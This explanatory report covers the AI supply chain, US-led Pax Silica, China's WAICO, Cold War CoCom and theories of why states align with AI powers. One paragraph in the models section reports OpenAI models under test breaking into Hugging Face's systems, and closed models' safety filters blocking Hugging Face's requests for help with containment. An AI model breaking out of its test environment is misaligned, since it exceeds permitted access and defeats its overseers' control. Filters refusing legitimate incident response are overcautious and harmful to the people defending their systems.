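# How states might form alliances around rival AI systems and fight over AI infrastructure

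## The parts of an AI system and the states that supply them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a coding agent depends on a long supply chain. Refineries produce the metals, a few firms build the machines that make chips, other firms make the chips, and data centres use those chips to train and run the software. Analysts call this chain the AI stack. The United States and China supply more of it than anyone else, and most other states buy from one or both of them. Both have begun to gather partners, the United States through a supply-chain declaration called Pax Silica and China through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). States might therefore form alliances around the two suppliers and fight over chips, data centres, cables and minerals.

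The fullest recent attempt to measure who supplies what comes from the research firm Rhodium Group. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI stack into eight layers and scores the United States, its partners and China in each. The partners are the rest of the G7, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The report converts each supplier's share of world production to a scale from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant), so 83 per cent of the market for etching machines becomes 3.3. It attributes production by place of manufacture where possible and otherwise by company headquarters. It then averages product scores into sublayers and sublayer scores into layers. For a few layers, it also includes the size of the home market or a measure of technical capability.

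| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors (machines and chips) | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure (data centres) | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (cables and networks) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

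A simple average gives a wafer-cleaning machine the same weight as a lithography machine, though the lithography machine is far harder to replace. Market shares also don't show how long a buyer would wait for a substitute, which is usually best estimated from how long earlier attempts to make one have taken.

### Minerals, machines and chips

Rare earths go into the magnets inside motors, robots and chip-making machines. Germanium goes into the glass cores of fibre-optic cable, which AI data centres use in large quantities. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium. Goujon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes roughly eight years to bring into production. A mine begun in late 2026 would therefore start producing around 2034, though projects already under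 way would deliver sooner. New refineries outside China may also struggle to find customers, because Chinese manufacturers buy more than half of the world's magnet-making rare earths.

Factories use many kinds of machine to make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The hardest to build is the lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern with light. By Rhodium's count, American and partner firms hold the entire lithography market, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial source of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Chinese firms are gaining ground in the other kinds of machine. Over the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew at an annualised 36 per cent, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China shrank by 3 per cent a year. Foreign firms still hold about three quarters of the Chinese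 market. No one knows how long China would take to replace foreign machines entirely. Goujon and colleagues describe a 2035 scenario in which most developments have favoured China, and even then Chinese firms have caught up in every kind of machine except advanced lithography.

Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the best-known AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Engineers label manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC's capacity below 7 nm is more than eleven times the 7 nm capacity of Huawei and SMIC, the leading Chinese producers. Rhodium estimates that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if yields stay poor, and for more than 6 million if nearly everything goes well. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

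To make AI chips, China needs not only processors but also high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed close to the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85 per cent of the market for this memory, and Micron, an American firm, has the rest. The United States forbids its sale to China, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has yet to prove that it can produce such memory in volume. China's record in ordinary memory gives some idea of how long catching up could take. The country depended wholly on foreign suppliers in 2015, and by 2026 CXMT was shipping ordinary memory two to three years behind the best, so a determined state with a huge home market needed about a decade to come close.

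In older chips, which manage power, sensors and motors, however, China had 40 per cent of world production in 2025 and is on course for about half by 2030. In the semiconductor row of the table, the United States alone scores 0.7, barely above China, while its partners score 2.5. American control over advanced chips depends on factories and machines in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

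### Power, data centres and cables

Electricity is the layer that states mostly produce for themselves. Goujon and colleagues calculate that by 2030 China will have enough spare supply for 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with the best American chips, more than double the American figure. China does not have those chips, and Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so the 280 gigawatts would do the work of about 110. That would still be enough to match the United States, so Chinese AI is limited by chips rather than power. American AI is limited more by power than by chips, because queues for grid connections, slow permits and equipment backlogs will restrict new supply until about 2030.

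Data centres use chips and electricity to provide compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on a very large set of examples. This can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model takes far less compute per request, but requests keep arriving for as long as the model is in use. Most users rent this capacity from cloud companies, which group their data centres into regions, each serving one geographical area. A region contains several availability zones, which are sets of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others working.

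American companies dominate this layer more than they do any other. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The partners score zero, despite the many data centres in Europe and Japan, because Rhodium based this layer on the capacity and spending of individual firms. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt therefore adds to the American total.

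A state that lost its American cloud supplier could not easily replace it with a Chinese one, because Chinese companies will have little capacity to build AI data centres abroad on a large scale before 2030. Chinese developers have themselves rented American chips in foreign data centres. They could do so because American export controls, which require a government licence to supply goods, technology or services to foreigners, covered the shipment of chips to China but mostly did not cover their remote use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for much of that remote use as well, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

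Cables and wireless networks carry the results to users. American and partner firms laid nearly 90 per cent of new undersea cable between 2020 and 2024, against 10 per cent for China. China's main cable builder, HMN Tech, concentrates on links to poorer countries. China's share is larger in wireless equipment, where Huawei and ZTE have made about half of all 5G radio sales outside China and the G7 since 2018. Both companies started from almost nothing in the 2000s, with a protected home market, so in this layer too a newcomer took about two decades to become a major supplier.

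### Models and applications

A developer can offer a model with closed or open weights. With closed weights, the developer keeps the model's parameters on computers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse to serve them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them without the developer's further consent. Leading American firms mostly sell closed models, while Chinese firms reach foreign users mainly through open weights. In 2025 Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, and American models for 31 per cent.

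Those downloads explain why China and the American side tie at 2.7 for models in Rhodium's table. Goujon and colleagues average test results with downloads of open-weight models, so the popularity of Chinese open-weight models offsets the American lead in capability. The tie therefore doesn't show that the two sides' most capable systems are equal.

Models are the quickest layer of an AI system to replace, and many companies already run several side by side. Hugging Face had to switch models during an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into its systems. It asked closed models for help, but their safety filters blocked its requests, so it contained the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A substitute run this way still needs chips and power, so how quickly a state can switch depends on how much of each it already has.

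Applications bring models to ordinary users. In business software sold by subscription, 37 American vendors each earn more than a billion dollars a year, and no Chinese vendor does. Companies build their daily work around this software and are slow to replace it, but AI coding tools are making home-built replacements cheaper. Consumer use is more even, at least by number of users. Among the 20 most popular AI apps in June 2026, American products had about 1.4 billion monthly users and Chinese products had 1.3 billion, though the users of the Chinese apps are largely in China. Rhodium also counts connected devices as a layer, and China's position in that layer has hardly changed. Its share of smartphone exports fell from 50 to 47 per cent between 2017 and 2023, despite a long effort by foreign firms to assemble elsewhere.

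Governments own little of this. According to Segal, American federal spending on non-defence AI research was $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. "American" supply therefore comes from companies that Washington can license, pressure or forbid, but does not run. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party controls Chinese firms much more firmly.

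### American and Chinese models in December 2026

The most capable AI models at a given time are called frontier models, and the best American ones are well ahead of the best Chinese ones on difficult tests. The research institute Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on another widely used index on 8 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. The gap of 18 points was up from 4 in January.

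Some of that widening comes from a change in the index's tests. In October the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), replaced several tests and moved 60 per cent of the index to private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on. Under the new tests, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12. Since then the top American score has risen by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1, and this further 6-point widening does reflect newer models.

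Chinese developers looked much closer to the American frontier in the summer, but they had not erased the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot, as nearly matching the frontier, only three months after US government testers had put another Chinese model eight months behind. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, as NDTV reported it, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a far smaller gap of about 3 per cent. A small percentage gap is weak evidence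 of parity, given the effect of one revision of the tests that same month.

Ordinary users notice less of a difference. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) lists the late-November scores from Arena, a website that collects blind votes on models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, and Kimi K3, the best Chinese entry, was 22nd with 1488. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the Google model about 56% of the time. The Chinese model may work well enough for a ministry that wants to summarise documents.

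Price now strengthens that case less reliably than it used to. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 per test task and scores 57, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 and scores 42. The next Chinese releases may also come late. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times. One cause of Z.AI's delay is better American protection against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese models are partly built in this way from their American rivals. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American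 output for training.

### Competition, confrontation and war

A rivalry over AI becomes a confrontation when two conditions both hold. First, suppliers demand exclusivity, so a state that takes one side's chips or models must give up the other's. Second, the two sides use coercion or force against each other's AI assets, which can be anything in the stack from a refinery to a data centre. Coercion here means threats or deliberate economic harm intended to change the other side's conduct. Force means physical attack, sabotage or a destructive cyberattack.

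Commercial competition meets neither condition. Firms cut prices, governments subsidise firms, and customers mix suppliers freely. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses Chinese open-weight models by default for its engineers' routine work and keeps frontier models for tasks such as planning, a mix that no exclusive supplier would allow.

Exclusivity can also exist without the rivals coercing each other. Washington has made trade deals conditional on a partner's alignment with American export controls, and it holds that Huawei's AI chips violate those controls. Huawei's attempts to sell small numbers of chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia have since had little success. The American policy pressures buyers to choose between suppliers, which satisfies the first condition only at the chip layer.

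The second condition is hardest to apply to export controls. A government is not attacking a rival's assets merely by declining to sell its own goods in order to keep a technological lead, but it may be doing so if it uses the refusal to extract a concession or to disable what the rival already has. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in August 2026, would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing certain machines already installed in Chinese chip factories. Goujon and colleagues expect those machines to degrade and eventually fail without service. In October 2025 China announced a licence requirement for foreign-made magnets containing as little as 0.1 per cent of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed it for a year as part of a trade truce. Both measures are much closer to coercion than an ordinary ban on sales.

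In a confrontation, the two sides contest the AI assets themselves and use only limited force. Open war is larger, and armies fight it for territory or a government's survival. They hit data centres along with bridges and power stations because these help the enemy fight. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be an open war because it would be fought over Taiwan, even though it would probably cut off most of the world's advanced chips.

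## What counts as an alliance or a bloc around AI

Commentators use "alliance", "coalition" and "club" almost interchangeably for the groups forming around American and Chinese AI. Asia Times describes Pax Silica as the formal version of a semiconductor and AI alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that others have called it a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The terms describe different relationships, which would lead states to behave differently in a crisis.

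An alliance is a commitment between states to support each other, usually with force, in stated circumstances. NATO members, for example, have agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Alignment is looser. A state is aligned with one side of a rivalry if others expect it to support that side, with or without a treaty. Israel has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, but few governments would expect the United States to stay neutral in a war against Israel. A bloc is a group of aligned states whose members cannot, in practice, also belong to the rival group, as with NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which never shared a member.

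Other ties are purely commercial. In a supply partnership, governments or firms agree to provide each other with particular goods, money or technology, as American and Taiwanese firms do with chips. A customer base is the set of buyers who use the same supplier, such as the engineers who download Chinese models from Hugging Face. Most of these engineers have never dealt with the Chinese government and have no obligations to it.

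### Four tests

Four tests help to tell these relationships apart. The first is binding obligation, which means that members have accepted a duty to which the others can hold them. The verbs are a good guide, since treaties usually use "shall", while political declarations use "intend", "support" or "seek". A binding duty can still leave members a lot of discretion. The North Atlantic Treaty requires each ally to assist the victim of an attack, but lets it choose how, with "such action as it deems necessary".

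A group passes the second test, exclusivity, if its members have to refuse the rival's chips or models, or stay out of its organisations. What the group does matters more than how its documents are worded. If the United States denied chip licences to every state that joined the Chinese-led organisation, the American group would be exclusive even if none of its declarations mentioned China.

The third test is whether members make decisions together, which takes more than regular meetings. The group must be able to decide a matter differently from how some member would have decided it alone, and that member must then comply.

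The last consideration is which members-only benefits a state would lose by leaving. Formally leaving is often easy. A state can leave NATO on a year's notice, but it stays because it would lose the alliance's protection. A state can depend on a group's leader and still lose little by leaving the group. For example, a state that left Pax Silica but kept buying Nvidia chips would lose very little.

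An alliance must pass the first test, and a bloc must pass the second. The other two are better guides to whether a group would stay together under pressure. A supply contract is also binding, but only for the goods it covers. A customer base passes none of the four tests, even if the customers would struggle to replace the supplier.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its declaration: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore (The Korea Times, 2025). The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended but did not sign, according to Asia Times. Taiwan came as a special guest, and India was absent.

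Accounts of the launch disagree even about who signed. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the Netherlands and the UAE among the signatories, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories, probably by including four that joined early in 2026. Treaties rarely cause this confusion, because a designated government or organisation keeps the official list of parties.

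The group then grew quickly. Qatar, the UAE, Greece and India joined in early 2026. At a second summit on 25 June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau announced new signatories including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten countries joined that week. The European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed on behalf of the EU.

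In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the June summit. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories in August, up from seven at the launch (ITIF 2026). The two totals match if Bean's includes the EU but not Taiwan. By November, press reports put the membership at 27.

The Netherlands was the most important of the June additions because the lithography firm ASML is based there. The Commission's signature is less useful to Washington because national governments in the EU issue export licences. The Dutch government, not the Commission, therefore decides whether ASML may ship a given machine to China.

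The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long. In it the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but they don't commit to doing anything specific by a specific date. They come closest to a promise when they agree to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and each government can decide which partners it trusts. Two days after the launch, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the declaration as "non-binding" (MDDI (2025)). Pax Silica therefore fails the first test, even though its name comes from a Latin word for a treaty, as the Atlantic Council points out.

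The declaration contains no procedure for making decisions, so it fails the third test too. Whether it is exclusive is less clear. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", but they do not name China. Each government decides for itself what is excessive or undue, so it could sign and still run its ministries on Huawei equipment. Washington may want more than the text requires. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a draft American letter that would tell signatories they could not also join China's framework. If Washington sent the letter and enforced it, the group would become exclusive without any change to the declaration.

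Taiwan's position is the best evidence of what a member would lose by leaving. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable partner of the United States in AI and semiconductors. Taiwan and the United States issued a joint statement on the declaration in January 2026, but Taiwan has not signed the declaration itself. TSMC still makes Nvidia's chips. The Netherlands also stayed outside the group for its first six months, while ASML kept supplying members' chip factories. If the two most important suppliers could stay outside without visible harm, a smaller member could probably leave without it too.

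Bean also lists the criticisms that Pax Silica is unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico. Canada is a founding member of NATO, so its absence shows that Washington did not simply convert its military alliances into an AI group. Bean still considers Pax Silica the best-placed plurilateral effort (one among a limited set of states).

### The AI Opportunity Statement

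On the sidelines of the June summit, 35 economies signed a separate and looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its signatories support regulation that favours innovation, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and hope to draw private investors into data centres and AI development. Because they only "support" pro-innovation policies and "aim to" champion them, a signatory could later pass a strict AI law without breaking a promise. MLex therefore overstates the text when it summarises it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation.

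The statement goes furthest where the signatories say they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. They can therefore imagine acting together as a supplier as well as buying from one, but they commit only to exploring it. They also want to advance "trusted" models, both open and closed, but do not define trust in a way that would rule out a Chinese open-weight model. The statement fails all four tests. It is some evidence of alignment, but weak, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing it.

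### Money and customs lanes

A group with vague texts can still hold its members with money, provided outsiders cannot get it. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor supply chains. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) found no record of how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full amount would pay for only a little over 1 per cent of an advanced chip factory, which costs about $20 billion.

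A smaller project might do more to discourage partners from leaving. At the June summit American officials announced $50 million in assistance and a platform called Pax Pass, which would help high-value AI goods move between partners. In August the State Department invited bids for a similar scheme, the Silicon Highway, starting in Panama. The operator would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and speed qualifying cargo through customs. Chips lose value quickly, so faster clearance would give firms an advantage over competitors without it, and a government might hesitate to give up its exporters' access.

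The Silicon Highway is still a proposal. Applicants had eight days to respond, and the public listing put the programme's total funding at $0, while the department spoke of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times does not treat the discrepancy as proof that the money was missing, but by 17 November it had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract. An AI system also might not have legal power to stop cargo, because customs decisions remain subject to national law. A US Senate committee has asked for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, but the request is not law.

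### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten of the Pax Silica governments, the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department described the declaration as a step from shared principles to a working partnership with "a common baseline and a path to act on it", in a press release covered by Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

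The baseline is a shared description of what needs protection. It has two parts:

- Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. They include technologies whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
- Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The concern is that disruption, hostile control or exposed data could seriously harm the signatories' economies and essential services.

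The ten governments also proposed five working groups, which would cover policies that favour innovation; the adoption of AI in important industries; supply-chain cooperation; secure investment and supply hubs; and security and resilience. The declaration uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what is usually called AI.

According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the agreement sets no automatic tariffs or trade bans and creates no duties equivalent to a treaty's. Any specific measure depends on later decisions by the participants. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies, so each would enforce its own rules. The wording is closest to an alliance's in the line "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which echoes NATO's language. But NATO members promise assistance after an attack,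 while these signatories promise only to be watchful, so the UAE could not use the agreement to require anything of Japan if an enemy bombed a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

The United States has mutual-defence treaties with four of the ten (Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia), but these are older and have nothing to do with AI. It has none with India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore or the UAE, so more than half of its partners in the declaration are not treaty allies.

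South Korea and Japan signed in San Francisco, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, did not. Without those two governments, a common approach to protecting chip technology would have a large gap. The smaller group may still find it easier to agree, and it could invite the others once it has something to offer.

Chinese state media treat the ten as a bloc. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls them "an exclusive small circle" and accuses them of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The group is small, but the declaration itself does not blockade anything. American export controls do restrict China's supply of chips, but they took effect years before Pax Silica existed.

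### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose a more formal structure, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states among the founders, and CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. That brought the total to at least 34.

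China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not a UN agency. Its legal form is much stronger than Pax Silica's, because states create intergovernmental organisations by treaty.

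A founding agreement normally enters into force only once a set number of signatories have ratified it, which often requires a vote in each parliament. Until then, a state that has signed subject to ratification need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The two ceremonies in July therefore did not by themselves put the full agreement into effect.

Once in force, the agreement would pass the first test in a narrow sense, because members of an international organisation typically owe it duties such as paying their contributions and respecting its legal privileges. Those duties don't make it an alliance. Nearly every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with its own binding treaty, but membership doesn't commit them to defend each other's telephone exchanges. For WAICO to be an alliance, its members would need a duty to help one another if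 someone attacked or cut off their AI. The aims listed on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, are instead international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair.

Whether WAICO can make joint decisions depends on the powers of its organs. International organisations commonly have an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a secretariat, but these organs' powers vary widely. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, while many assemblies can only make recommendations. The Chinese foreign ministry's emphasis on "extensive consultation" suggests that WAICO would seek consensus and make recommendations. It would easily pass the test of joint decisions if one of its organs could impose a technical standard on a reluctant member or decide which members received Chinese chips.

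*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists increasing access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. This does not entitle members to such access, and China is poorly placed to make it a benefit of membership. Its best-known models have open weights, so a ministry in a non-member state can download the same model as a ministry in Laos, which is a member. Compute is scarce, and China can offer foreigners little of it before 2030. A state that left WAICO in 2027 would keep its copy of any Chinese open-weight model and would probably lose few chips, because it would have received few.

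WAICO does not look exclusive either. Serbia, a founder, is a candidate to join the EU, which has signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Some members do seem cut off from the American side, but WAICO is not the reason. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran were under heavy American sanctions long before they signed and could not legally buy advanced American chips. Part of the difference in membership between the two groups therefore comes from older quarrels and is not evidence that AI is splitting the world.

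### CoCom

Neither group has gone as far as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its European allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the communist states. CoCom worked in Paris from 1950 until 1994. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear technology, and industrial goods with military uses. The members negotiated the lists together, and each wrote them into its own export law. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union applied to the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. These decisions were fully joint, since the United States could block a French sale.

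The members had an informal understanding rather than a treaty, and for years they avoided admitting in public that the committee existed. They complied partly because they all feared the Soviet Union and partly because the United States could punish them if they didn't. A 1951 US law allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. In 1987 it emerged that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The US Congress responded the next year by barring Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

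CoCom thus failed the first test and did well on the others. However, it was exclusive only about sales. West European states bought Soviet gas throughout the 1980s, and when the United States tried to penalise European firms for supplying pipeline equipment in 1982, their governments told them to honour the contracts. CoCom also controlled trade with China more strictly than trade with the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra restrictions on its own and other members followed.

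The San Francisco Declaration imposes no binding duties, so it does not create an alliance. But CoCom had no binding duties either, and it restricted a rival's supplies for forty years. Whether Pax Silica could do the same depends on what its working groups produce. If the security group drew up a common list of controlled chips and machines, and members agreed to ask each other before licensing an exception, Pax Silica would be much like CoCom, even without a treaty.

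That would be harder to do now. CoCom's members sold little to the Soviet Union, whereas foreign toolmakers still dominate the Chinese market, so a common embargo would cost Japanese and Dutch firms far more than CoCom cost their predecessors. Most CoCom members also relied on American troops for their defence, which India does not. When the members dissolved CoCom in 1994, they could not agree to keep the veto, and under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each state decides on its own licences.

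### What each group would need

| Test | Pax Silica would need | WAICO would need |
|---|---|---|
| Binding obligation | A treaty with specific duties, such as sharing chips in a shortage | Ratification, and duties beyond running the organisation |
| Exclusivity | A rule against Chinese AI chips or WAICO membership, with penalties | A rule against American chips or models |
| Joint decisions | A shared control list and a vote on exceptions | An organ that can bind members on standards or supplies |
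| Cost of leaving | Chip licences, money or fast customs lanes for members only | Compute or closed models for members only |

The United States could create two of these by itself, exclusivity and a penalty for leaving. It already licenses exports of advanced chips, so it could reserve the easiest terms for members that stayed out of WAICO. Joint decisions would be the hardest for it to accept, because it would have to let countries such as Japan or India block an American export. It accepted such vetoes in CoCom, but they applied only to exceptions to an embargo that the United States already wanted.

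The hardest test for China to meet is that members must lose something by leaving. It could keep new models closed and offer them only to members, but open models are its main way of reaching foreign users. Exclusivity would be nearly as difficult. Brazil or Vietnam would have to give up access to the world's most capable models and most of the world's rented computing capacity in return for chips that China does not yet have to spare.

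### Groups built around a model

Pax Silica is about more than chips. Its declaration lists frontier models as an area for partnership, and Carnegie argues that the State Department presented it from the start as more an AI initiative than a semiconductor one. But its spending plans don't fit that description, since the proposed money would go to minerals, factories, semiconductor supply chains and cargo transport. WAICO's remit includes AI services, but its members have not gathered around any particular Chinese model.

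At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models from companies such as Anthropic, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). This is the nearest thing to a group built around models, though leaders were still working out the scheme when the summit ended.

A scheme like this could pass the test that Pax Silica fails most plainly. The developer of a closed model can serve one country and refuse another, and it can stop serving a country that leaves. That country would start losing access the same day, whereas a country cut off from new chips could keep using its existing ones for years. A country that lost access to the model would have to turn to older American models, if it could still get them, or weaker Chinese open-weight ones.

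## Why a state would align with an AI power

Pax Silica and WAICO require little of the states that sign up to them. Real alignment with one AI supplier requires more, and a government may have to refuse a rival supplier's chips, give up some control over its own policies, or host data centres that an enemy might want to destroy. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about why states accept such burdens. They were writing about armies and treaties, but their theories also give different reasons why a state would align with a great power that offers AI.

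Suppose a middle-sized country borders China, runs its banks and ministries on American cloud services, and has no company that can build a frontier model. The United States offers it advanced chips and access to closed models, while China offers open-weight models, courses for its engineers and a seat in WAICO.

### Balancing against a threat

Older theories held that states ally against whichever power is strongest. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, argues that they ally against whichever power threatens them most. He calls this balancing, and he calls the opposite choice, siding with the source of the danger, bandwagoning. He thinks balancing is safer, because a state that joins a dominant power has to trust in "its continued benevolence". A state also has more influence in a weaker coalition, which needs it more. In Walt's theory, a threat has four sources:

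- Aggregate power is a state's total resources, including its population, industry and technology. A lead in AI adds to it.
- Proximity matters because armies lose strength with distance. Cyberattacks do not, so AI makes a distant power somewhat more threatening than it used to be.
- Offensive power is the ability to attack others at an acceptable cost. AI that finds flaws in software increases it.
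- Offensive intentions are the aims that other governments attribute to a state. AI affects these only through what the state does with it.

Walt's theory explains why most other industrial states sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though it was much richer than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was closer, and these states thought Moscow was more aggressive. But Walt expects some weak states to give in to a threat, especially if they have no ally within reach.

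He argues that "bribery", his term for economic and military aid, makes existing alliances work better but rarely creates one between states with no common interest. If he is right, the same would be true of offering AI.

China is large and next door, so the border state's choice would depend mainly on whether its government thinks China means it harm. If so, it would turn to the United States even if American models were no better than Chinese ones. If not, it would buy American AI as an ordinary customer without taking sides. It could even side with China against the United States. American companies run its banks' computers, and a government that feared American sanctions more than Chinese troops would seek Beijing's protection.

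### Joining the stronger side for profit

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt studied only states that already faced a serious threat, most of which resist rather than give in. Walt therefore left out unthreatened states that joined the stronger side because they expected to gain from it. Schweller calls this bandwagoning too, and thinks it is common. He argues that states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains.

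Schweller's examples are mostly about money and land. In 1670 Charles II of England agreed to join France in attacking the Dutch, in return for £225,000 a year and some territory. In 1805 Bavaria promised Napoleon 20,000 troops, and Napoleon promised to make Bavaria more powerful. Napoleon lost such followers by attacking his own allies and neutral states, and Schweller thinks the coalition that defeated him would never have formed otherwise.

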